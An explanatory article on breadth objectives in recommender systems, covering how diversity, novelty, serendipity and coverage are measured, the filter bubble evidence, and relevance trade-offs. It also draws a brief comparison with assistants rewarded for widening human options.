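# Diversity, novelty and serendipity objectives in recommender systems, and what they suggest about AI assistants rewarded for widening human options

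## What recommender systems optimise, and why breadth was added

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a person, usually by predicting what that person will choose or like. Recommenders compile playlists, suggest products and films, and order the posts in a social media feed. Elaine Rich built the first one, Grundy, in 1979. It asked readers questions about themselves, sorted them into types and suggested books to match. Today's systems mostly use records of behaviour instead, such as clicks, purchases and minutes watched.

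For about two decades, researchers and platforms have also added terms to recommenders' objectives to widen what people see. These terms, called breadth objectives here, favour lists that are more varied, less familiar or more surprising than the best predictions alone would give. More recently, some AI researchers have proposed assistants that are rewarded for expanding what a person is able to do. That proposal is new, but researchers have studied breadth objectives in laboratory studies, simulations and trials on live platforms, and this older work may offer some guide to what such assistants would do.

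### The recommendation loop

Most recommenders combine two methods. Content-based filtering finds items with features similar to those of items a person has liked. Collaborative filtering finds people with similar histories and suggests what they liked. The system then ranks the candidate items, aiming to put the one the person wants most at the top. Relevance is how well an item fits the person's predicted preferences, and accuracy is how well the prediction or ranking matches what the person turns out to like.

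*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides recommendation into three stages. First, the system collects data on what users do. A model then learns from those data how likely each user is to take up each item. Finally, the system serves each user the items with the highest predicted likelihood, and users' responses become training data for the next round.

The model needs something countable to predict, and on commercial platforms that is usually engagement: recorded use, such as clicks, streams, watch time or return visits. Twitter gave outsiders an unusually clear view of this when it released its engagement formula in 2023. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, no major social media platform had published one before. For each user and tweet, the system estimated the probability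 of each of several actions, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a tweet and a 2 per cent chance of replying to it, and that the platform weights a like at 1 and a reply at 10. The tweet's score is 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.30. Tweets with higher scores appear higher in the feed.

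This sum doesn't depend on the other tweets in the feed, so if ten nearly identical tweets have the ten highest scores, a system that ranked by the sum alone would show all ten. Variety therefore requires a separate rule or term. The newer feed code of X (formerly Twitter) includes a step that lowers the scores of posts from an account that has already appeared, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. This step spreads attention over more authors, but it is a modest breadth objective because they may all be writing about the same thing.

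Engagement is also an imperfect guide to what people want. Ranking by clicks and likes relies on revealed preference, the idea that people's behaviour shows what they value. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse. Users also did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked. A better measure of preference does not necessarily add breadth, however. The study also tested a feed ranked by what users said they wanted, which contained less anger and hostility but showed signs of reinforcing echo chambers, where people mostly see views they already hold.

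The loop can narrow what a person sees because the system learns only from what it has shown. A missing click may mean that the person disliked an item, or that the item never appeared. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives the example of two imaginary film viewers with different tastes. If the recommender chooses films based on its own earlier guesses, it never collects the ratings that would distinguish the two viewers, and it wrongly treats their tastes as identical. Showing films at random would provide those ratings. The same process favours popular items, because they attract more data, which leads to more recommendations and then more data.

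How far this goes in practice is less clear. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations in which repeated passes through the feedback loop made users' behaviour more alike, and the users whose behaviour converged most lost the most satisfaction. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reports a more mixed result from simulating shoppers with Amazon purchase records. The loop led each shopper to buy a wider range of products (higher individual diversity), but shoppers as a group concentrated their purchases on fewer products (lower aggregate diversity). Whether recommenders narrow choice can therefore depend on whether a study measures breadth for each person or across all users.

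### The filter bubble hypothesis

The best-known worry about narrowing is the filter bubble, a phrase the activist Eli Pariser popularised in 2011. The hypothesis is that personalisation gradually surrounds people with material that matches their existing tastes and opinions, and hides the rest. This idea has done much to make breadth objectives attractive, especially in news, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests.

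Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues (2022), in *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, reviewed the social science literature and found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. They also concluded that echo chambers are much less widespread than people commonly assume. The question is hard to settle partly because researchers do not always agree on what the terms mean. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) lists studies with conflicting results. In one, recommendations reinforced people's existing political beliefs. In another, when users with strong political views began watching moderate content, the recommendations shifted after about 30 videos.

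Some of the most direct experimental evidence comes from *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and gave participants either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, the slanted recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the Computational Social Science Lab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small vulnerable groups. The experiments also tested whether slanted recommendations change opinions, not whether ordinary personalisation narrows what people watch. A person's viewing could shrink to three topics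 without any change in their politics.

### Why accuracy was not enough

The case for breadth began with the practical complaint that accurate recommendations are often useless, and it does not depend on filter bubbles. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a grocery shop whose system suggests bananas to every customer who has not yet picked any up. The prediction is accurate because almost everyone buys bananas, but every customer already knows about them and has decided whether to buy some today. It would be far more useful to recommend a new frozen food that the customer has never heard of and would love.

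Herlocker and colleagues attributed part of the problem to how researchers tested their systems. A standard test hides some of the items a person has bought or rated and checks whether the algorithm can recover them. This rewards obvious suggestions, because the hidden items are things the person found without help. Accuracy also seemed to have little room left to improve. Many new algorithms had an average error of about 0.73 on a five-point rating scale, and well-tuned older ones did about as well. People give the same film different ratings on different days, and Herlocker and colleagues suspected that this inconsistency set a "magic barrier" that no algorithm could pass.

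Two years later McNee, Riedl and Konstan went further. *Being accurate is not enough* (2006) argues that researchers' narrow focus on accuracy was misguided and had harmed the field, since the recommendations that score best on standard metrics are sometimes not the most useful. The paper describes its arguments as informal, and it calls for measuring other things without offering an experiment to show that users would be happier. The call still succeeded, and by 2012 Amatriain, Castells and colleagues, a group of workshop organisers that included staff of Netflix and LinkedIn, described it as a general consensus that errors in predicted ratings were far from enough to judge a recommender by.

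A 2001 study by Swearingen and Sinha, cited by Herlocker and colleagues, had already given a reason for caution about breadth. Users liked getting some recommendations they already knew, even though these contained no new information. Familiar suggestions gave them grounds to trust the system. Users were also more likely to say they would buy familiar items than unfamiliar ones, but they tended to prefer unfamiliar items when downloads were free. How much breadth people want seems to depend on how much they would lose by choosing badly and how long they have used the system.

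### Diversity, novelty, serendipity and coverage

Four words recur in this literature. Each has several competing formulas, but the ideas are simple enough to state in words.

Diversity is how different the items in a set are from one another. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a search for "orange". A diverse page of results includes the colour, the fruit, the telecom company, the Dutch royal family and the river in Namibia, while a page without diversity shows only results for the meaning the system rates most likely.

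Novelty is how unfamiliar an item is to the person. If a system recommends a film you had not heard of by your favourite director, the film is novel to you. A recommender seldom has data on what you have heard of, so designers often use unpopularity as an approximation, because you are less likely to have heard of a film that few people have seen.

An item is serendipitous if it is both unexpected and valued by the person who encounters it. Herlocker and colleagues point out that an unknown film by your favourite director probably isn't serendipitous, because you would likely have found it yourself. A film by a director new to you would be serendipitous if you turned out to love it.

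Coverage, in the sense that matters most for breadth, is the share of available items that the system as a whole ever recommends to anyone. An online shop that sells 10,000 products but only ever recommends 500 of them has a coverage of 5 per cent. High coverage is not always desirable, since a good system should leave out products that nobody wants.

Verbal definitions of novelty and serendipity also differ slightly. Herlocker and colleagues define serendipity so that every serendipitous recommendation is also novel. Vrijenhoek and colleagues disagree, arguing that an article you read years ago can be a welcome surprise when events make it relevant again, and that a new weather forecast is novel without being a pleasant surprise. The dispute affects design, because a system that removes everything a person has already seen will never recommend the old article.

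### Assistants that reward options

A robot or software assistant usually has to work out what a person wants before it can help. This goes wrong when there are many possible goals or when the true goal is missing from the list the designers supplied. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed an assistant that helps without inferring the person's goal. It is rewarded for increasing the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can influence which future states come about. Roughly, someone has high empowerment when many different futures are possible and their own actions determine which one happens. An option-rewarding assistant is an AI assistant trained or designed to increase empowerment or a similar measure of available options.

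Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors, A to D. The person wants to go through C. A robot that tries to guess the person's goal picks B by mistake and opens only that door. A robot that aims at empowerment opens both B and C, and the person walks through C without having told the robot anything. Opening A or D as well would add nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. A simple count of open doors would not reflect either fact. Recommenders face a similar difficulty. A list can look varied because it includes items the person has no use for, like door A, or the same thing under several names, like door D.

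Recommender systems with diversity objectives and assistants rewarded for widening human options both optimise a measurable stand-in for breadth. The resemblance is close in Du and colleagues' user study. True empowerment takes too long to compute while a person is at the controls, so they rewarded a substitute called the "Diversity Bonus", which simulates futures from the present state and measures how widely the end states spread. In both kinds of system, the designer has decided that more variety, or more reachable states, will serve users well, but users did not ask for either measure. Someone who opens a music app wants something to listen to, not a particular average distance between songs, and someone in a blocked hallway wants to get to the other end.

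Whether recommenders are a useful precedent for AI assistants rewarded for widening people's options depends on four questions about how adding breadth has worked out. One is whether measures of breadth match what people experience. A playlist can score as diverse on its genre labels and still sound monotonous, and a song can score as novel because it is unpopular even if the listener has played it all year. In 2004 Herlocker and colleagues described finding good metrics for novelty and serendipity as an open problem.

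Even if people notice the added breadth, they may not be more satisfied with it. Clicks alone cannot show whether they are, because people click on things that they say make them feel worse, so people's own reports of satisfaction are especially important evidence. The benefits of breadth must also be weighed against its drawbacks, since an unfamiliar item that a person dislikes wastes their time and may lower their trust in the next suggestion.

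Exposure diversity is how varied the items a person is shown are, and consumption diversity is how varied the items they choose, watch, read or hear are. A platform can raise exposure diversity overnight by changing its ranking, but consumption diversity rises only if people take up the wider range they see. It also matters whether that change in behaviour lasts after the platform stops showing the extra variety.

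Someone still has to decide what counts as broader. Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe several theories of democracy that would each produce a different "diverse" news recommender. Under a liberal theory, a reader who freely chooses cat videos and celebrity news is well served, but under a critical theory the system should push the same reader towards marginalised voices. Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of theory to the media companies. In Du and colleagues' assistant, the designer sets how much empowerment counts against other rewards and how far ahead the assistant looks when it measures the person's options.

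## How diversity, novelty and serendipity are measured

A breadth objective needs a number that software can calculate for any list of items, usually without asking the people who will see the list. Researchers have proposed many formulas for diversity, novelty and serendipity. Each depends on a decision about what counts as different, unfamiliar or surprising, and a small change in that decision can change which list scores best.

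### Diversity within a list

The most common measure of diversity is the mean distance between pairs of items. The designer first chooses a distance d(i, j), which is 0 when items i and j are identical and grows as they become less alike. The diversity of the list is the average over every pair:

mean distance = (sum of d(i, j) over all pairs) ÷ (number of pairs)

In this invented example, a film service can offer five films to someone who mostly watches thrillers. Films A, B and C are thrillers with predicted relevance of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Film D is a documentary with relevance 0.6, and film E is a musical with relevance 0.4. Films of the same genre are 0.2 apart, and films of different genres are 1 apart. All three pairs in the list ABC are 0.2 apart, so its mean distance is 0.2. In ABD, one pair is 0.2 apart and the other two are 1 apart, so the mean is (0.2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.73. In ADE,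 every pair is 1 apart, so the mean is 1.

A second approach ignores distances and looks only at category labels. Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory, is a measure of how evenly items spread over categories. If p(c) is the share of the list that falls in category c, then

entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where the sum runs over the categories present. ABC has only one category, so p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0 the entropy is 0. ABD is two-thirds thriller and one-third documentary, which gives −(⅔ ln ⅔ + ⅓ ln ⅓) = 0.64. ADE has three equal shares and scores ln 3 = 1.10, the highest value a list of three can reach. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural and the bit when it has base 2.

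| List | Mean distance | Smallest distance | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A, B, D | 0.73 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| A, D, E | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.10 |

The middle column shows a variant from *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation*, a survey by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), that uses the smallest distance between any two items instead of the mean. Replacing the thriller C with the documentary D doesn't raise this score, because the list still contains two similar thrillers. A designer who mainly wants to avoid near-duplicates might prefer the smallest distance, while one who wants a wide overall range might prefer the mean. Entropy ignores differences between films with the same label, so three thrillers score 0 whether they are almost identical or have nothing else in common.

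None of these three measures depends on the order of the list. But people pay most attention to the top, so a long list can feel repetitive if its first few items are alike, even if the rest vary. Wu and colleagues describe variants that address this, such as one that averages distances only between items close together in the list.

All three measures also ignore relevance, and all three give their highest score to ADE, which includes the musical that this viewer is least likely to want. Wu and colleagues point out that picking items at random from different topics could score very well on such measures. Search researchers therefore developed metrics that combine relevance and variety. In α-nDCG, one of the best known, each item contributes its relevance, reduced by a factor of 1 − α for every earlier item on the same topic. With α = 0.5, and leaving out the metric's usual discount for lower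 positions, ABC scores 0.9 + 0.425 + 0.2 = 1.53, ADE scores 1.90 and ABD scores slightly higher, at 1.93. With α = 0.9, ADE would score highest by a wide margin. The value of α reflects the designer's view of how much repetition matters, and that view will affect which films a system chooses if it re-ranks the five to maximise such a score.

### Choosing the categories

Entropy depends heavily on how the categories are defined, even when the films and the viewer stay the same. Suppose the film service replaces the label "thriller" with spy film, heist film and psychological thriller, and A, B and C each get a different label. Every list in the table now contains three categories and scores 1.10 nats, so the measure no longer distinguishes between them. If the service instead groups documentaries and musicals under "other", ADE drops to 0.64 nats and ties with ABD.

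Distance measures have the same problem, though it is harder to see. Many systems represent each item as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treat two items as close when their embeddings point in similar directions. Embeddings learned from viewing records may put two films close together because the same people watch them, while embeddings built from plot summaries may put them far apart. Wu and colleagues also describe a distance that varies from person to person because it compares the reasons for two recommendations. If two films are recommended because of the same items in someone's history, the distance between them is zero for that person, but it could be large for someone with a different history.

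Wu and colleagues argue that counting the topics in a list comes closer to human judgement than averaging distances between embeddings, because people look for different topics and do not calculate distances. This is plausible, but they did not test it on users, and people may disagree about what the topics are. Schedl, Zamani and colleagues (2017), in *Current Challenges and Visions in Music Recommender Systems Research*, describe a qualitative study by Lee in which listeners judged automatically generated playlists. Listeners often complained that consecutive songs were too similar and that the playlists lacked variety. Some meant variety of genre or style, while others meant different artists. A playlist of ten jazz songs by ten musicians would satisfy only the second group, and its entropy over genres would be zero.

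A finding that diversity rose or fell means little unless readers know which categories or distances it is based on. In news, the choice of measure is openly political, as Vrijenhoek and colleagues illustrate with competing theories of democracy.

### Novelty as unpopularity

The standard formula for novelty starts from the share of users who have already seen, bought or rated an item:

novelty = −log₂(popularity)

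A film that half of all users have seen has a novelty of −log₂(½) = 1 bit, and a film seen by 1 user in 64 has 6 bits. Each halving of the audience adds one bit. The novelty of a list is usually the average over its items, so a list of these two films would score 3.5 bits.

The logarithm gives infinite novelty to any item that nobody has used. In *SPADE*, Vente, Peirsman and colleagues (2026) scored randomly chosen recommendations on five public datasets, and the average novelty was infinite on three of them. A single unused item can make the average infinite, so it is a poor target for a recommender. Schedl and colleagues recommend moderate novelty values, because people may be unable to understand or judge items that are too far from anything they know.

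More seriously, the formula contains no information about the person receiving the recommendation. It gives a film that half of all users have seen only 1 bit, even when the recommendation goes to someone who has never heard of it. A silent-film enthusiast may already know dozens of films that 1 user in 10,000 has seen, yet each would count for more than 13 bits. A designer can use popularity to estimate how likely a typical user is to know an item, but breadth objectives are supposed to serve particular users, and the approximation is least accurate for those with unusual tastes.

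A person's history on a platform only partly shows what they already know because, as Schedl and colleagues note, listeners may know a song from somewhere else. One listener interviewed for *What Is Serendipity?* (Binst, Michiels and Smets, 2025) knew that Spotify's Discover Weekly playlist would leave out anything he had already played on Spotify. But he knew far more music than he had played there, so the playlist could still include a familiar song he had not heard in years. He liked coming across such a song even though it was not new to him.

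"New" can mean several things even when researchers ask people directly. Someone might never have heard of a book, have heard of it but not read it, or have read it long ago. A system that hides everything a person has clicked on treats the first two cases alike.

### Breadth for one person and breadth for everyone

The measures so far apply to one list. A platform may also want to know how widely its recommendations range over the whole catalogue. Coverage, often called catalogue coverage, measures this:

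catalogue coverage = (number of distinct items in all lists combined) ÷ (number of items in the catalogue)

If the film service has two viewers and shows ABC to one and ABD to the other, the lists contain four of its five films, so coverage is 80 per cent. Some authors, including Schedl and colleagues in their survey, use "coverage" to mean the share of ratings that the system can predict, which can be 100 per cent even if the system recommends the same ten songs to everybody. Neither kind of coverage measures reachability, which is whether a user could get the system to recommend a given item by changing their behaviour.

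Coverage counts an item that appears once the same as one that appears a million times. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, takes these differences into account. It is 0 when every item appears equally often and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all appearances. Entropy can also measure how evenly appearances are spread if the shares p refer to individual items instead of categories. Higher entropy means a more even spread.

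Breadth for one person and breadth across the population can move in opposite directions. Suppose four listeners each play a different one of four songs. After the service introduces a new recommender, they all play the same two of those songs. Each listener now plays two songs instead of one, but the group as a whole plays two instead of four.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What the four listeners play | A; B; C; D | AB; AB; AB; AB |
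| Songs per listener | 1 | 2 |
| Entropy over songs, each listener (nats) | 0 | 0.69 |
| Different songs across all listeners | 4 | 2 |
| Entropy over songs, all plays together (nats) | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Gini index over the four songs | 0 | 0.5 |

Each listener now hears a wider range of songs, but the population as a whole hears fewer. Nobody listens to songs C and D anymore, and four people with different tastes now listen to the same songs. Barlacchi and colleagues' simulated shoppers showed the same pattern.

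Recommendations can be diverse for each user but not across the whole system, or the other way round. Wu and colleagues describe a system that recommends a single category to each user, but a different category to every user, so each list is narrow even though the system as a whole is broad. They also describe a shop that shows all its customers the same five bestsellers, chosen to be unlike one another. Every customer gets a diverse list, but the shop sells almost nothing except those five products.

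Whether individual or aggregate diversity matters depends on whose interests are at stake. A listener has no direct reason to care what strangers hear, but musicians outside the charts do, as does anyone who worries about a shared culture becoming uniform. Averaging individual scores therefore does not measure aggregate diversity. The same formulas can be applied to what people see or what they choose, so readers of these studies need to check whether a result concerns exposure or consumption, and whether it concerns individuals or the population.

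### Competing definitions of serendipity

Serendipity is harder to calculate because it has two parts. In the general form that Schedl and colleagues give, it is the share of a list that is both unexpected and useful:

serendipity = (number of items that are unexpected and useful) ÷ (number of items in the list)

Researchers usually use ratings to decide which items are useful. In the film example, suppose a film is useful if its relevance is at least 0.5, which rules out only the musical. They disagree much more about how to decide whether an item is unexpected.

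Some metrics count an item as unexpected when it is far from the person's history. For the thriller viewer, the documentary and the musical are unexpected, so ABC has a serendipity of 0. ABD and ADE each score ⅓ because the documentary is the only film in either list that is both unexpected and useful.

Another family of measures compares the list with the output of a simple recommender, often one that shows everybody the most popular items. An item is expected if the simple recommender would also have suggested it. Suppose the thriller A and the documentary D are this month's biggest hits. B and C now count as unexpected, so ABC scores ⅔ and ABD scores ⅓. ADE scores 0, because its only unexpected film is the musical, which is not useful. This reverses the order of the lists, although both calculations are meant to measure the same quality.

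Vente and colleagues criticise both families. Distance from a person's history ignores popularity, so a worldwide hit can score well simply because the person has not watched it yet. The result of a comparison with a simple recommender depends on which one the researcher picks. They also describe a metric based on how much sooner the system shows an item than the person would have found it alone. This is close to the everyday meaning of a lucky find, but it requires detailed records of what people discover without help, and such records rarely exist.

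Hasan and Bunescu (2023), in *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems*, define surprise by how much an item changes the system's picture of a reader. Their method keeps an estimate of how much the reader likes each topic, together with the uncertainty in that estimate. After every book and rating it revises the estimate, and the surprise is the size of the revision. (Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) They then multiply surprise by the rating, after subtracting 3 from the reader's one to five stars:

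serendipity = (stars − 3) × surprise

A book with a surprise of 0.5 gets a serendipity score of 1 if the reader gives it five stars and −0.5 if the reader gives it two, so an unpleasant surprise doesn't count as serendipity. Surprise can come from an unfamiliar topic or an unexpected rating, so a book on a topic the reader normally dislikes can score highly if the reader loves it. The score can be calculated only after the reader has rated the book, so to recommend something new, the system finds similar readers in its records and picks a book that scored highly for one of them.

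Hasan and Bunescu tested the method with records from the book site Goodreads. They labelled 449 books read by four users according to whether the topic was surprising at that point in the user's history, and their surprise scores matched the labels much better than simple distances did. Hasan did most of the labelling, rather than the four readers, so the result shows that the method can reproduce an outsider's judgement of when someone's reading changed direction, which may differ from what the reader felt.

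In 2023, Kotkov, Medlar and Glowacka defined an item as serendipitous if it helps the user achieve a goal other than the ones they came with. The definition doesn't mention surprise, so someone who wants a film to relax with, and finds that it also improves their Spanish, has had a serendipitous recommendation even if the film was an obvious choice. According to Binst, Michiels and Smets, a follow-up study in 2024 found considerable differences between three groups of items: those that met this definition, those that were relevant, novel and unexpected, and those that users themselves called serendipitous.

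### A formula tested without users

SPADE (Serendipitous Pareto Distance Evaluation), which Vente and colleagues presented at a workshop in September 2026, is an attempt to fix the calculated metrics. It scores an item by its distance from the obvious recommendations, meaning items that are popular or that resemble what the person already likes.

SPADE first gives each item two coordinates between 0 and 1 for each user, popularity and similarity. Popularity is the number of people who have used the item, divided by the number for the most popular item. Similarity is based on pointwise mutual information, which compares how many people have used both of two items with how many would have done so by chance. If 10 per cent of users have seen one film and 20 per cent another, 2 per cent would be expected to have seen both by chance. If 4 per cent have actually seen both, the ratio is 2 and the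 pointwise mutual information is log 2. SPADE adds up these values over the person's history, after an adjustment that stops rare items from producing extreme scores, and rescales the total.

The next step is to find the items that no other item beats on both popularity and similarity. Vente and colleagues treat these items, called the Pareto front, as the least serendipitous choices. An item's score is its straight-line distance to the nearest point on the front. In an invented example, the front consists of a blockbuster with popularity 0.9 and similarity 0.3, and a close match to the user's taste with popularity 0.2 and similarity 0.9. An obscure and unusual film with popularity 0.1 and similarity 0.2 is 0.81 from the blockbuster and 0.71 from the close match, so its score is 0.71.

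The last step accounts for relevance by counting only recommendations that appear in a part of each person's history that Vente and colleagues had hidden. In one of their examples, a viewer mostly watched dramas, crime films and thrillers, and science fiction made up 9 per cent of the total. The hidden part included *Retroactive*, a little-known 1997 science fiction film with a popularity of 0.005. SPADE would give a recommender its highest score for suggesting this film, because it lay further from the front than anything else the viewer had chosen.

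To test the metric, they ran five recommendation algorithms, including one that chose items at random, on five datasets of films, news and academic papers. On MIND, a news dataset, users had chosen almost none of the random algorithm's recommendations, yet it scored highest on two established measures of unexpectedness. SPADE improves on those measures, since the random algorithm scored only 0.004 on it, compared with 0.234 for EASE, the most accurate algorithm.

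On all five datasets, SPADE also ranked the five algorithms in exactly the same order as a standard accuracy measure did. This is likely because incorrect recommendations score zero, so an algorithm with more correct ones scores higher. But if a serendipity score always favours the most accurate system, it gives a platform no reason to choose any other, a problem Vente and colleagues do not discuss. The test includes no case in which a slightly less accurate algorithm produced better surprises, which a separate measure of serendipity should be able to detect.

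Nobody asked the users either. A hidden item is something the person found without help from the recommender being tested, a weakness that Herlocker and colleagues identified in accuracy tests in 2004. The record shows that someone chose the film *Retroactive*, but not whether they found it by luck or through a friend, or whether they liked it.

### What users describe

Binst, Michiels and Smets studied serendipity from the users' perspective. Between July and December 2024, they interviewed 17 people in Belgium, aged 20 to 60, about discoveries they had made on platforms such as Spotify, Instagram and Netflix. They noticed that most earlier papers described serendipity as something a user experiences but measured it with data about the system. Many also required recommendations to be both relevant and unexpected, but these requirements conflicted because the papers measured relevance as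 similarity to a person's history and unexpectedness as distance from it.

The researchers concluded from the interviews that an experience is serendipitous only if the encounter feels fortuitous, the content feels refreshing and the person finds it enriching. Each of these can take several forms. Content can be refreshing because it is completely new, differs from the person's usual choices or revives an old interest. It can be enriching because it is useful, moving, inspiring or intriguing.

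Some of the discoveries fit the usual formulas well. One man bought moccasin-style shoes he would never have looked for and grew to love them. Another said the series *One Piece* felt like a real find because he might easily have missed it, whereas he had expected to see *Avatar* because of the hype. His account supports the idea that popularity makes a recommendation feel less lucky.

Other discoveries would score badly. One participant found a new wave band from Belarus through Spotify's song radio, then more bands like it, and now goes to a new wave festival every year. Binst and colleagues call this taste-deepening serendipity because the music suited a taste he already had. SPADE gives low scores to items that closely match a person's history, so it would probably score the band low. Another participant heard a Taylor Swift song in a TikTok trend, remembered he had once liked it, and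 went on to collect her records and travel to one of her concerts. The song was familiar and extremely popular, so a novelty formula would score it near zero.

The interviews also suggest that adding up separate scores for the parts of serendipity is a mistake. If a researcher rates each part from 1 to 5, a video that feels very fortuitous and very refreshing but worthless totals 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, while a video rated 3 on every part totals 9. The worthless video gets the higher total, although it isn't serendipitous by Binst and colleagues' definition. They suggest setting a minimum for each part instead.

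Seventeen interviews can show that these kinds of experience exist, but not how common they are. All 17 participants lived in Belgium, and ten were under 31. They described discoveries they still remembered, so small pleasures forgotten within an hour would be hard to capture this way.

### Asking people directly

If serendipity is an experience, the obvious way to measure it is to ask users about it, but researchers have often done this badly. ResQue, a widely used questionnaire, has no question about serendipity, and its developers recommend its novelty questions instead because people confuse the two ideas. *The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026) reports that other researchers have written their own questions. Some asked whether an item was a pleasant surprise, and others asked whether users could have found it by themselves. Each group concluded that its system produced serendipity,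 but they had asked about different experiences.

Binst and Smets published their own questionnaire in October 2026, after 27 interviews in three rounds of nine. Participants used a familiar platform, such as TikTok, YouTube or the clothing shop Zalando, for a while, and then answered draft questions while explaining aloud how they understood them. After each round, the researchers rewrote the questions that had caused trouble.

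The trouble often came from words that researchers assume are clear when they define metrics. Some participants did not understand "novel", and many thought "new" and "familiar" referred to whether content was unusual for them. The final version instead asks whether they came across something they had not seen before or did not know about. "Unexpected" was difficult too. One 69-year-old Spotify user said he expects to find music he doesn't know, because that happens when he spends enough time there. People also confused a single item with the whole session. Someone who opened Instagram to be entertained and saw a funny video might call the encounter intended, even though they had not been looking for that video.

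The questionnaire has separate scales for the different forms of serendipity, and a researcher picks the ones that fit the system's purpose. A study of taste-broadening serendipity would ask whether something was fortuitous, unusual and intriguing. A condition is met if the person at least somewhat agrees with one of its questions, and the experience counts as serendipitous only if the same item, or the same session, meets all three. This avoids the problem with sums, where a high score on one scale can make up for a low score on another.

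The interviews also led Binst and Smets to drop two requirements from the 2025 definition. The first was that every serendipitous encounter be unintentional, but people who open a music discovery app are looking for discoveries and can still be lucky. The second was that the encounter have no negative side. One participant, who is paid in US dollars, saw worrying American news as something that might harm his life, and Binst and Smets point out that bad news can be worth having. What a calculated metric is supposed to measure has therefore changed within about a year, even for the same group of researchers.

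The best evidence on the gap between calculated and experienced serendipity comes from a 2017 study by Li Chen, Ningxia Wang and Yonghua Yang. They compared several calculated metrics with users' answers to a single question about whether a recommendation was a pleasant surprise. Binst and Smets report that the correlations were small and mostly not statistically significant. The metrics may be poor, but the single question may also be too blunt, since it doesn't distinguish the pleasure of solving a problem from that of finding a new hobby.

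Binst and Smets propose to settle this by matching each metric to the experience it seems designed for. For example, they would check distance from a person's history against the scales for unusual and intriguing content, and comparison with a popularity-based recommender against the scales for useful and hard-to-find content. They have not yet run these comparisons. They interviewed 27 people to test whether the questions were understandable, and 16 of them had a master's degree or a doctorate. The questionnaire still needs trials with larger and less educated groups before it can serve as a standard for judging formulas.

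## Theory and simulation: when breadth conflicts with relevance

After choosing a measure of variety, a designer still has to decide how much relevance to give up for it. In the film example, every list that includes the documentary or the musical leaves out a thriller the viewer would probably like more. Theorists disagree about how serious this conflict is, largely because they make different assumptions about what people do with a list and whether their tastes change.

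### Building a list one item at a time

The standard way to trade relevance against variety is maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998 for reordering documents and producing summaries. The system builds a list step by step. At each step it scores every remaining item and picks the one with the highest score:

score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × greatest similarity to any item already picked

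The designer sets λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the penalty for similarity disappears and the system ranks by relevance alone. Lower values put more weight on avoiding repetition.

The five films show how this works, with the same relevance as before (0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for A to E). Two films of the same genre have a similarity of 0.8, and films of different genres have a similarity of 0. With λ = 0.7, the scores are as follows:

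| Film | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (thriller) | 0.63 | picked | picked |
| B (thriller) | 0.595 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| C (thriller) | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| D (documentary) | 0.42 | 0.42 | picked |
| E (musical) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The first pick is always the most relevant item, because the list is empty and there is nothing for it to resemble. Once A is on the list, the other thrillers lose 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 points each, so D is the second pick. B is the third, because it still scores higher than the musical after the penalty.

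With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.4. D again has the highest score in the second step, at 0.30. In the third step, B scores 0.425 − 0.4 = 0.025, below the musical's 0.20.

| λ | List | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 2.55 |
| 0.7 | A, D, B | 2.35 |
| 0.5 | A, D, E | 1.90 |

Adding a second genre lowers relevance by 0.20 points, and adding a third lowers it by another 0.45. Relevance also falls in jumps. Any λ between 0.65 and 0.79 produces a list of A, B and D in some order, but at 0.63 the musical replaces B. The jumps would be smaller on a service with thousands of films, because it would usually have another film that is nearly as relevant and slightly less similar.

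The formula treats variety as something worth having in its own right and, like α-nDCG, leaves the designer to decide how much it counts.

The conflict is also less regular in practice than the formula implies. *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems* (2008) describes a hybrid of two algorithms, one aimed at accuracy and the other at diversity. With the right mixture, the hybrid improved both on three datasets. The researchers measured accuracy with the kind of hidden-item test that Herlocker and colleagues had criticised.

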